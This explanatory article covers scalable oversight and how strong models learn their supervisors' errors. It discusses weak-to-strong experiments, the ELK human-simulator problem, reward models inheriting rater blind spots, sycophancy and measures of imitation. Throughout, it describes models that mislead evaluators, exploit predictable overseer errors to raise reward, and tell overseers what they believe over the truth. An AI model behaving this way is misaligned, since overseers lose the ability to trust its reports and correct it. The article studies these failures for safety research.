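# When strong models learn their supervisors' errors: a limit on scalable oversight

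## What does it mean for a model to imitate its supervisor's errors?

Supervisor imitation is a training failure in which an AI model learns to reproduce its supervisor's judgments, including the mistakes. The supervisor, which may be a person or another model, provides labels, ratings or comparisons, and training adjusts the model being taught, called the student, until its answers match those judgments. This becomes a problem when the student is more capable than the supervisor. The student may learn the task the supervisor intended and become better at it than the supervisor, or it may learn to answer as the supervisor would, even on questions where the supervisor is wrong and the student could have answered correctly.

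Suppose a software company wants a model that checks code. A reviewer marks each of 1,000 short programs "correct" or "faulty". She is careful, but she tests the programs only on small numbers, so she always misses one kind of fault. Some programs halve a whole number by ordinary division and then drop the fraction. This gives the right answer for 10 or 10,000, but past about sixteen digits the computer starts to round, and the answer can be wrong. She marks all such programs "correct". The company then trains a large language model on her verdicts. The model has already processed a lot of code, including discussions of this fault, and can recognise it.

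Say that 600 of the programs work, 300 fail on small numbers and 100 fail only on large ones. Two different rules would let the student do well on her labels:

| Programs | Number | Reviewer's label | Is the code correct? | Would the reviewer approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 600 | correct | yes | yes |
| Failing on small numbers | 300 | faulty | no | no |
| Failing only on large numbers | 100 | correct | no | yes |

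The rules give different answers only on the last 100 programs. A student that judges whether the code is correct gets all 1,000 programs right but matches only 900 of the labels, while one that predicts whether the reviewer would approve matches all 1,000 labels but gets only 900 programs right. If the company scores its students against the reviewer's labels, the better code checker gets the lower score. To find out which student checks code better, the company would need the correct answers (ground truth).

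A student can reproduce the reviewer's errors without modeling the reviewer. It could judge each program by whether it works on small numbers, and on these programs that rule gives the same answers as predicting whether the reviewer would approve. The opposite extreme is what alignment researchers call a human simulator, a model that answers every question by predicting what a human judge would believe.

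Real reviewers have habits of this sort. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited computer science and electronics students to judge model-written programs. In a pilot study, these evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complex inputs such as large integers. Different evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63. The verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark (0.59) than with whether it was correct (0.49).

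### How judgments become training

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, here the programs with the reviewer's labels. For each program, the model outputs a probability that the right label is "correct", and the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the reviewer's label more probable.

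The usual penalty, called cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. Suppose the reviewer labelled a program with the rounding fault "correct". A student that is 95% sure the program is faulty gives that label a probability of 5% and incurs a penalty of about 3.0, while a student that gives it 95% incurs a penalty of about 0.05. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the program works. The interpretability team at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, writes that a model would ideally learn the intended task and ignore the flaws in its training data, but that it could lower its loss further by also modelling the supervisors' inaccuracies.

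For many tasks, people find it easier to compare two answers than to label one, and developers of chat assistants have relied heavily on such comparisons through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works. People first compare several responses to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response they preferred. The developer then trains the assistant by reinforcement learning to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

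A common formula for the middle step, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) set out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, turns scores into predicted preferences:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two responses. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of two points predicts that people choose A about 88% of the time. Training sets the scores so that the predictions fit the recorded choices. If the code reviewer keeps preferring tidy programs with the rounding fault to clumsy ones without it, the reward model will learn to score the tidy, faulty programs higher, and the assistant will learn to write them.

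Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities in this process: whether an answer is correct, how a person rates it, and how the reward model scores it. The human rating is a proxy for correctness, which takes too much work to establish at scale. The reward model's score is a proxy for the rating, because people can't rate answers at every step of training. The reward model learns from human ratings, so it picks up the raters' blind spots before anyone uses it to train an assistant.

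### Why small models stand in for people

The company in the example can easily fix the problem by hiring a reviewer who also tests large numbers, as long as such a reviewer exists. Burns and colleagues describe a case where an assistant writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, and no human could reliably tell whether the program does what the user asked or is safe to run.

Scalable oversight methods aim to keep supervision reliable as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists the main ones. In debate, two models argue against each other so that a weaker judge hears of flaws it would have missed. Other methods split a hard evaluation into simpler questions that people can answer and then combine the answers. These methods remain largely research proposals, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from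 Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using them in production.

All of these try to improve the supervision. One can also leave the supervision as it is and hope that the student generalises beyond it. Sources differ on whether this counts as scalable oversight. Burns and colleagues treat the two approaches as complementary, while Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* puts both under scalable oversight. Supervisor imitation matters to both approaches, because better supervision leaves fewer errors to copy, and generalising beyond the supervisor means not copying the errors that remain.

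To test whether a superhuman system has learned the truth or its reviewers' opinion of it, an experimenter needs to know the truth, which is often unavailable on tasks that people cannot judge. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman system. They chose a task whose answers they knew but withheld.

Their procedure begins by fine-tuning the small model on correct answers, which makes it a competent but fallible supervisor. The small model then labels a new set of examples. The experimenters fine-tune one copy of the large model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. They fine-tune another copy on the correct answers to see how well the student could have done. The student's accuracy usually falls between the supervisor's and the second copy's, and the standard measure of success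 is the share of the gap between those two that the student closes. When the student is more accurate than its supervisor, they call this weak-to-strong generalization.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, includes a task much like the code reviewer's, in which models must determine whether a program solves a given problem. The supervisor has half a billion parameters and the student has four billion. The training problems are easy to medium, and some of the test problems are harder.

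The set-up is practical because it needs no human labellers, works with any pair of models on any task with known answers, and can produce results within hours. But a small language model is an odd substitute for a person, and Burns and colleagues name two important differences between the experiment and people supervising future systems. First, future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from text that people wrote, whereas nothing in a large model's pretraining specifically teaches it to predict a small model's mistakes. Future systems may therefore copy their supervisors' errors much more easily than the students in the experiment do. Second, the student's pretraining text already contains examples of people doing the experimental tasks well, while a future system may have no examples of superhuman performance to learn from. Both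 differences could make the experimental results look better than they should.

### Errors that a student can learn

A second reviewer might test programs properly but mislabel one in ten at random. Her labels would be 90% accurate, just like the first reviewer's, but a student would learn something different from them. Of the 100 programs that fail only on large numbers, she would correctly mark about 90 as faulty, so a student could learn the right answer from the majority. The first reviewer marks none of them as faulty. Her mistakes are systematic, meaning that they follow a pattern a student can learn, and more labels from her will not correct them.

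Adding reviewers helps only with random errors, which the other reviewers will usually outvote. If ten reviewers all skip large numbers, they will approve the rounding fault unanimously. Experts can share errors too. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light waves travel through a medium, the luminiferous aether, despite the lack of supporting evidence. They expect that AI systems trained on research tasks that people systematically misjudge will make the kinds of mistakes that later human review tends to miss.

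Whether a pattern is learnable depends on the student as well as the supervisor. An error that is effectively noise for a small model may follow a rule that a larger model learns easily. The theoretical result in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) is that a student inherits the components of its supervisor's error that it can represent, and may filter out the rest. Whether an error counts as systematic therefore always depends on which student is being trained.

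A student that approves the faulty programs is imitating its supervisor only if it can recognise the rounding fault and approves them anyway because its training rewarded approval. A student that cannot recognise the fault would behave the same way, and even a perfect reviewer might not have helped it. The copy of the student trained on correct answers helps to separate the two cases. If the copy flags the fault, the ability was within the model's reach, and training on the reviewer's labels did not bring it out. When researchers in this area say that a model "knows" something, they usually mean only that the ability is within its reach in this sense.

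Anthropic compares the imitating model to a pupil who takes tests written by a less intelligent teacher. The pupil learns to give the answers that earn high marks, even while knowing they are flawed. The comparison fits best when the model can predict where the teacher's marks diverge from the truth, because it can't exploit the difference otherwise.

### Sycophancy toward users and toward overseers

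Models can also give an answer they could have identified as wrong because the user has just endorsed it, which is usually called sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as affirming a stance that the user has stated or implied, even against factual accuracy or sound judgment, and they exclude mistakes that a model would make without such a cue. In an example from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a model was asked whether someone who left no tip when collecting takeaway food was in the wrong. It answered no in 14 of 15 samples when asked neutrally, but yes in 4 of 5 when the user added "I think the author is in the wrong". Models also do this when the facts are beyond dispute. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), they agreed with plainly false sums to follow a user's opinion, even when they could identify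 the opinion as incorrect.

Sycophancy toward overseers, the subject here, is a tendency to give the answers that the people or models behind the training signal believe or will approve of. It behaves differently from sycophancy toward users. A code checker that is sycophantic toward its users will pass the rounding fault for a user who likes the program and may reject it for one who doesn't. A checker that has absorbed its reviewer's beliefs will tend to pass the fault for everybody, even when nobody in the conversation has expressed an opinion. The standard test for sycophancy would miss this, because it only measures whether the answer changes when an opinion is added to the question.

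Models can learn to flatter users from a systematic error by their overseers. Shapira and colleagues argue that if the people who compare responses tend to prefer the one that agrees with the user, the reward model will learn to favour agreement. But overseers' preferences are only part of the origin of flattery. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measured 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. Every model that had only been through pretraining deferred to claims in the prompt. Dropping a correct answer because the user objected was largely absent at that stage, but present in every model after later training. Flattery alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned its overseers' mistakes.

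Burns and colleagues ran an experiment where the two kinds of sycophancy coincide. They added a sentence to every question, in which the user gives the weak supervisor's label as a personal opinion and asks what the model thinks. The students could then copy the supervisor just by agreeing with the user, and in most cases they ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor.

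## Why might training teach the supervisor's beliefs instead of the truth?

A student's training loss depends only on how well it predicts the supervisor's labels. Where the supervisor is consistently wrong, the student can lower its loss by making the same errors. This seems to imply that a student trained on unlimited labels can never become more accurate than its supervisor, but only under strong assumptions about the data, the student and the supervisor. Researchers disagree about how closely real training meets those assumptions.

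### The argument for a ceiling

Suppose a supervisor always gives the same label to the same question. The student's loss on that question is zero if it gives the label a probability of 1, and positive otherwise. The average loss is therefore lowest when the student is certain of the supervisor's label on every question, including those the supervisor gets wrong. If the student can represent any rule, and labels are unlimited so that every question comes up in training, only an exact copy of the supervisor's judgments minimises the loss. A supervisor who is right 90% of the time then produces a student that is right 90% of the time, however capable the student was before training.

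A less consistent supervisor gives label y to question x with some probability p(y|x). If the student's probability for that label is q(y|x), its expected loss on the question, summed over the possible labels, is

−Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The first term, the entropy H(p), measures how unpredictable the supervisor's label is, and the student cannot change it. The second term, the divergence D(p‖q), measures how far the student's probabilities are from the supervisor's, and it is zero only when they match. The student with the lowest loss therefore still copies the supervisor, including the supervisor's inconsistency.

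Adding supervisors does not by itself remove the ceiling. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) consider a student trained on labels that each come from a randomly chosen expert. The student with the lowest loss reproduces the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's. The proof assumes that the student samples its answers from the probabilities it has learned.

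In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied the same reasoning to training that never stops. He wrote in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* that if developers keep collecting labels, sometimes make mistakes and do nothing clever to fix or ignore them, the model will end up predicting the labels "no matter how good our inductive bias is". An inductive bias is a learning method's preference among rules that fit the data equally well. It can determine whether a model learns the truth or the supervisor's beliefs when few examples distinguish the two, but mislabelled examples eventually outweigh it as they accumulate.

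All of this limits only the student's answers, not what it has learned from other sources, such as pretraining text or sensor readings. The student could therefore represent a fact its supervisor has missed and still give the supervisor's answer.

### The diamond in the vault

The best-known description of such a model comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and traps. The system is built around a predictor, which takes the camera's view so far and a sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

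Some of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera, so that the picture still shows the diamond on its pedestal and it looks safe to the people watching. To predict that picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering.

The obvious remedy is to ask. The developers add a second component, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be confident of the answer, including clumsy break-ins where the tampering is easy to see. Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

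- The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

Christiano and colleagues define the difference between the translator and the simulator precisely by assuming that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. The person's network might contain one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The predictor's network might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The translator computes the person's variable from the predictor's variables. The simulator runs the person's inference on the video, which it can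 do without being motivated to please anyone.

The two part ways when the camera is misleading. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrate this with two worlds that look identical on video:

| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes |
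| A thief took it and hacked the camera | Diamond on pedestal | No | Yes |

If the people who label the training situations ever make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and the direct translator does not, so the simulator fits the data better. Christiano and colleagues therefore write that learning the translator requires, in some sense, "zero systematic error". They treat this difficulty as secondary because they see several promising ways to remove or tolerate mistakes, and because even perfect data might not be enough. Without mistakes, the two reporters give the same answer to every training question and have the same loss, so which one training finds depends on the inductive bias.

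Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise this second difficulty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Training may instead produce an agent that simulates the evaluation. Their running example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers' feedback cannot depend on it directly, even though the model may be able to infer it.

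The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't give a probability for the bad outcome, which could be high or negligible for a particular model. It covers only strategies that depend on behaviour, so it doesn't apply to methods that examine the model's internal workings.

### Errors that a model can predict

So far the student has only answered questions, but when developers train it by reward, it also chooses what the supervisor sees. Anthropic describes this case with two quantities. R is the reward developers can compute, such as whether human annotators judge an answer to be correct. R* is the reward they would give if they knew whether the answer was correct. The supervisor's error is R − R*.

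This difference does no harm if a model cannot predict which answers will get too much credit, because its best strategy for a high R is then to aim for a high R*. But a model that understands human error well enough to predict R − R* can also raise its reward by giving answers that people overrate.

Suppose the code reviewer from the earlier example approves correct but clumsy programs 80% of the time and tidy programs with the rounding fault 95% of the time. If approval earns 1 point, the expected R is 0.80 for a correct program and 0.95 for a faulty one, while R* is 1 and 0 respectively. The error is therefore −0.20 for the correct program and +0.95 for the faulty one, and a model trained on R will learn to write the faulty one.

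When a student is trained on a fixed set of labels, it encounters the supervisor's mistakes only as often as they occur in that set. Reward training can expose it to more of them, because the model can shift towards the answers the supervisor judges least reliably. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises this worry about debate. A judge might be wrong on only a small fraction of ordinary questions, but trained debaters could steer most of the debate towards those questions.

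A reviewer's error rate on ordinary programs is therefore a poor guide to her error rate on programs that a model has optimised for her approval. A model that exploits its supervisor's errors can be less accurate than the supervisor, whereas the perfect imitator in the ceiling argument is exactly as accurate.

### How many labels does it take?

Real training sets are finite, so a model may still learn the truth instead of the supervisor's beliefs. The minimum description length principle offers one way to estimate how likely this is. Under this principle, the best rule is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the data, which consists of the rule itself and a list of the labels it gets wrong. Neural networks don't carry out this calculation, but it shows how the number of labels, the error rate and the complexity of the errors trade off against each other.

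Suppose that a supervisor gives 10,000 yes-or-no labels, of which 1,000 are wrong. The truthful rule predicts the other 9,000, so its description must also say which 1,000 labels are exceptions. For a share e of exceptions, this takes about

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

bits per label. At e = 0.1 this comes to 0.469 bits, or about 4,690 bits for the whole set. A rule that imitates the supervisor perfectly has no exceptions, but it must describe how the supervisor goes wrong. Imitation therefore gives the shorter description if it takes fewer than 4,690 bits more than the truthful rule. With only 1,000 labels the limit is 469 bits.

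| Labels | Bits for the exceptions, 10% errors | Bits for the exceptions, 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 469 | 81 |
| 10,000 | 4,690 | 808 |
| 100,000 | 46,900 | 8,080 |

If the supervisor's pattern of error takes 3,000 bits to describe, the truth has the shorter description up to about 6,400 labels, and imitation has it beyond that. A supervisor with a 1% error rate and an equally complicated pattern could give about 37,000 labels before imitation had the shorter description. More accurate labels delay this change but don't prevent it, which agrees with Christiano's point about training that never stops.

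Random errors behave differently because they have no short description. If the 1,000 wrong labels are scattered at random, a rule that reproduces them must in effect contain a list of them, which takes the same 4,690 bits. Imitating the supervisor therefore saves no bits, and memorising the list doesn't help predict the supervisor's next mistake.

Most supervisors make both patterned and random errors. If 500 of the wrong labels follow a pattern and 500 are random, a student that learns the pattern still needs about 2,860 bits to list the random errors. Learning the pattern therefore shortens the total description if the pattern itself takes less than about 1,830 bits to describe. A student can also learn only some of a supervisor's patterns. On this account, it will tend to copy errors that are common and simple and correct those that are rare or complicated. Formal results on inherited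 error address the same question in more realistic models of learning.

The reviewer who never tests large numbers is a bad case because her pattern is common, and a model that already has the concept of a program failing on large inputs could describe it in very few bits. If 50 bits are enough, imitating her gives the shorter description after little more than 100 labels.

Christiano and colleagues give a stricter rule of thumb for their vault. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, they would tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. If training takes a billion examples, they would want about one error in a billion. They think careful labelling might reach even that lower rate, as long as people can decline to answer when unsure.

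### Is the truth the simpler rule?

The calculation leaves out what the student already knows, which is Burns and colleagues' main reason for optimism. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should also have some sense of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only needs to draw out this ability rather than teach it, and flawed labels may be good enough for that.

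Using a concept that the model already learned in pretraining adds few bits to the description length. Christiano similarly suggests thinking of neural network training as favoring parameters close to the starting ones. If the pretrained model already distinguishes working programs from broken ones, a small change may be enough to make it report the difference. A short training run might then end before the model learns the supervisor's errors, although researchers have measured some overfitting to weak labels.

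Pretraining also teaches a model a great deal about people. In his 2021 post, Christiano gave illustrative, unmeasured figures for a very capable model. The model's picture of the world takes a trillion bits. Answering honestly takes another 10,000, because the model needs rules for putting its own concepts into human language. Predicting the human answer takes only another 1,000, because a world model good enough to predict people already covers how they use words, and the rule only has to point to the part that represents what a person would enter in the training set. With these figures, imitation takes 9,000 fewer bits than honesty, even if the training answers contain no mistakes.

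To simulate a person, a system that has no ready-made model of people must learn everything the person believes about the world and how they draw conclusions from evidence. To translate, it only needs to learn how each human concept appears in its own terms. Christiano and colleagues agree that translation looks simpler at first, and they considered favouring it by penalising complexity during training.

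They rejected this as a general solution because translation may become harder as the AI system improves. Suppose people ask how many visitors are in a room. A predictor that models the room as solid objects could answer with a fairly simple rule. One that models it as molecules would need a longer rule, and one that models it as atoms or physical fields would need a longer one still. The person being simulated stays the same in each case. *ELK Proposal* includes the same concern, that translation probably gets harder as the predictor becomes more sophisticated, while simulating a human does not. If so, imitation could become the easier rule for later models, even if it is the harder one for today's.

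Penalising computation time looked more promising to Christiano and colleagues. The simulator must reason through the person's whole picture of the world to answer a single question, while the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. But the penalty helps only if the training questions require difficult enough reasoning, and the researchers could not show that a suitable set of questions exists. ARC later invited outside proposals and received 197. It grouped about 90% of them into families and published counterexamples to the approaches, but it awarded prizes to 32 proposals that had survived the counterexamples listed by then.

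Much therefore depends on how closely a model's concepts resemble ours. If a model uses roughly the same concepts as people, it needs little translation to report honestly what it has worked out. Christiano and colleagues thought that language models might mostly think in human concepts, but also that some of their thinking might be quite alien and have no short explanation. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, another post from 2021, Christiano reported his impression, from seven years of conversations with machine learning researchers, that a large fraction of the optimists expected to find a way to make sufficiently smart models report their beliefs honestly. Many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole project.

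Another response is to change how the model interprets the labels. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes treating each sentence in the training data as a record that a certain author wrote it. The model must explain this record with hidden variables, which always include whether the sentence is true. A single fact can explain what many sources wrote, so it should be a simpler explanation than a separate habit for each source. A misconception that all the sources share could also be a simple explanation, so the design still needs evidence to distinguish shared misconceptions from facts.

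### When mistakes average out

The ceiling for a group of experts was based on the assumption that the student draws its answers at random from its learned probabilities. Users of language models can change how answers are drawn with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model gives each answer with its learned probability. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always gives the most probable answer.

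If the reviewer tests programs properly but mislabels one in ten at random, a student that has learned her behaviour perfectly gives "faulty" a probability of 90% on a faulty program. At a temperature of 1, the student is right nine times out of ten, as she is, but at a temperature near zero it is right every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature works as a majority vote among the experts who supplied the data, and that the student can outperform all of them if the vote does.

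They tested this on chess. From a database of about a billion online games, they selected games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, and trained a separate model on each selection to predict the moves. The training data included neither the ratings nor the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of around 1500. The gains came mainly from large improvements in a small share of positions, which fits the idea that weaker players often play reasonably until they make one blunder. If different players blunder in different positions, the move most of them choose in a given position is usually sound.

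The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the data, since a vote removes only mistakes that the voters don't share.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the experts directly. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could have seen them in pretraining, and simulated experts who each held some true beliefs and some false ones. With 100 experts who were each correct on only 20% of the facts and whose errors were independent, a fine-tuned GPT-2 model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

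Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote can fail. They describe two other ways a student can outperform the individual experts it learns from. In skill selection, people write more about what they understand, so most of the text on a legal question comes from lawyers. The student can then learn the lawyers' answer even if most people would get the question wrong. In skill generalization, the student combines facts that no single expert knew together. Their experiments on skill generalization used experts who stated no false facts, so they don't show whether it would work if the experts made systematic errors.

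None of this helps with a single consistent supervisor. The reviewer who skips large numbers approves every program with the rounding fault, so a student that has learned her behaviour gives "correct" a probability of 100%, and lowering the temperature has no effect. The same is true of a group whose members all share the habit. Averaging can make a student more accurate than every individual in a group, but the student will still learn a belief that most of the relevant labels support. Evidence of sycophancy in models trained on human feedback suggests that models can learn shared preferences in this way too.

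### Tasks that a machine can check

The ceiling applies when a supervisor's judgment decides which answers count as right. For some tasks, a program can check the answer instead, by running a test or verifying a proof. R then equals R* for the property being checked, and the model gains nothing by copying wrong human beliefs about the answer.

Under these conditions, AI has already solved mathematical problems that people had not. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the solutions to hard problems. Later that month, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI announced an AI proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Both proofs have versions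 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about whether a conjecture is true or an argument looks promising, so it can accept a proof that no mathematician would have found.

Better instruments can also move the boundary between what we infer and what we observe. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence astronomers first inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846 Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree. Developers can sometimes replace inference with observation too, for example by measuring sunshine and scoring the weather reporter's answers against the measurements. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that every fact of interest will become directly observable.

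A mechanical check also covers only what its designers specified. If the code reviewer replaces her verdicts with automatic tests but none of them use large numbers, every program with the rounding fault will still pass. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody has to judge whether that statement matches the original question.

Many tasks that matter for overseeing AI have no such check. One example is deciding whether a body of evidence shows that a system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues warn that the overall assessment could be overconfident even if each study is correct.

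## How is imitation of a supervisor measured?

Most measures of imitation compare the student's answers with both the supervisor's answers and the correct ones, because a wrong answer could be the student's own mistake rather than one copied from the supervisor.

Suppose a small model, the supervisor, labels programs "correct" or "faulty", and a larger model, the student, learns from those labels. A third model, the ceiling model, is a copy of the student that learned from correct labels instead. The experimenters then test all three on 1,000 new programs whose correct labels they know. The supervisor is right about 700 of them, and the ceiling model about 900. The student agrees with the supervisor on 95% of the programs the supervisor labeled correctly and on 60% of those it mislabeled.

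With only two possible answers, a student that disagrees with a mistaken supervisor must be right:

| | Programs | Student agrees | Student disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 700 | 665 (student right) | 35 (student wrong) |
| Supervisor wrong | 300 | 180 (student wrong) | 120 (student right) |

The student is therefore right about 665 + 120 = 785 programs, an accuracy of 78.5%. It agrees with the supervisor on 665 + 180 = 845, or 84.5%.

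### How much of the gap does the student close?

Burns and colleagues call their measure of success the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

In the example, the PGR is (78.5 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.425, so the student closes 42.5% of the gap. A student that copied all the supervisor's answers would have a PGR of 0.

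A low PGR doesn't prove imitation, however. Another student might agree with the supervisor on only 560 of the 700 programs the supervisor judged correctly, and on 75 of the 300 it misjudged. This student is also right about 785 programs (560 + 225), so its PGR is also 0.425. But it shares only a quarter of the supervisor's mistakes, and most of its errors are on programs where copying the supervisor would have helped. Longer training might help this student but could make the original one worse.

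PGR is also unreliable when the gap is small. If the ceiling were 72% instead of 90%, each extra point of student accuracy would raise PGR by 0.5. EleutherAI calculated PGR not from accuracy but from the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The team excluded four datasets on which the supervisor, student and ceiling model all scored above 0.999, because there was almost no gap to recover.

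A developer may care less about the ceiling than about the alternatives available with the same resources. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore defines an "outperforming ratio", which compares the student with a strong model trained on a small set of correct labels. The ratio is that model's excess error divided by the student's, where excess error means error above the lowest achievable level. If perfect accuracy is achievable and the alternative model reaches 85%, the ratio for the student in the example is 15 / 21.5, or about 0.7. A value below 1 means the developer would do better to train on the few correct labels than on the weak supervisor's labels, even if the student's PGR is positive, as it is here.

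### Agreement on right and wrong answers

Student-supervisor agreement is the share of test items on which both give the same answer, 84.5% in the example. It requires no correct labels, but it counts both shared knowledge and shared mistakes. The ceiling model, which is far more accurate than the careless student, could agree with the supervisor on 75% of the programs, compared with 63.5% for the careless student. So higher agreement may mean that a student has learned more of the task, more of the supervisor's errors, or both.

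If the supervisor's accuracy is known, agreement does give a minimum for the number of shared mistakes. The supervisor has only 700 correct answers, so at least 145 of its 845 agreements with the student must be shared mistakes. Burns and colleagues used this comparison to infer that their students were copying some errors, because agreement was often noticeably higher than supervisor accuracy.

Comparing agreement with the student's own accuracy gives another threshold. Both figures include the 665 programs that student and supervisor both judged correctly, so they differ only on the programs the supervisor misjudged:

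agreement − student accuracy = (180 − 120) / 1,000 = 6 points

On a two-choice task, the student's agreement with the supervisor is higher than its accuracy exactly when it repeats more than half of the supervisor's mistakes. When agreement is lower than accuracy, the student fits the truth better than it fits the labels it learned from. Burns and colleagues observed this in a handful of settings with a modified training method.

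Splitting agreement by whether the supervisor was right is more informative. In the example, the student reproduces 95% of what the supervisor got right and repeats 60% of its mistakes.

### Mistakes the student would have made anyway

The 60% figure still overstates copying. Some programs are hard for every model, and some test sets contain wrong labels, so two models can both give the right answer and still appear to share a mistake.

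The ceiling model provides a comparison because it never trained on the supervisor's labels. Suppose it gives the same wrong answer as the supervisor on 75 of the 300 misjudged programs, or 25%. The student's rate is 60%, so training on the supervisor's labels would account for the difference of 35 percentage points, or 105 programs. This subtraction is an illustration, not an established measure, and it assumes that the two models would have had the same difficulties if both had learned from correct labels.

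Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a finer comparison. They divide the test items into four groups, according to whether the supervisor and the ceiling model are right, and measure the student's accuracy in each. With the figures above, the groups are:

| | Ceiling model right | Ceiling model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 675 | 25 |
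| Supervisor wrong | 225 | 75 |

The best place to look for imitation is the 225 programs that the supervisor misjudged and the ceiling model judged correctly, because the model was capable of judging them correctly. If the student gets all 75 of the hardest programs wrong, the other 105 of its 180 shared mistakes are among these 225, and it has copied 47% of the errors it could have avoided. If it gets some of the 75 right, it has copied more of the 225, up to 80% if it gets all 75 right. Unlike the subtraction, the four-way split can distinguish these possibilities.

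The split also shows that a student could score above the "ceiling". On 25 programs the supervisor is right and the ceiling model is wrong, so a student could learn something from the supervisor that the ceiling model did not learn from correct labels. A student that was right on every program that either model got right would score 92.5%, for a PGR of 1.125. Goel and colleagues call this complementary knowledge and argue that earlier work underestimated how much a student could gain from a weak supervisor.

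### The same wrong answer

On a two-choice task, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. Questions with more options allow a stricter test of copying, because the student can choose a different wrong answer from its supervisor's. If both are wrong on a four-choice question and the student picks at random among the three wrong options, they will match a third of the time. A student that matches its supervisor on 150 of the 180 questions both get wrong, instead of the roughly 60 expected by chance, has probably not made those mistakes independently.

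A model that chooses the same wrong option as its supervisor may still not have copied it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared existing models on four-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same option substantially more often than the one-third expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because one wrong option was attractive. Neither paper trained one model on another's labels. A match on the wrong option is therefore better evidence of imitation than a shared failure, but it still has to be compared with how often the ceiling model chooses that option.

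Goel and colleagues designed a similarity measure that takes the choice of wrong answer into account. Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

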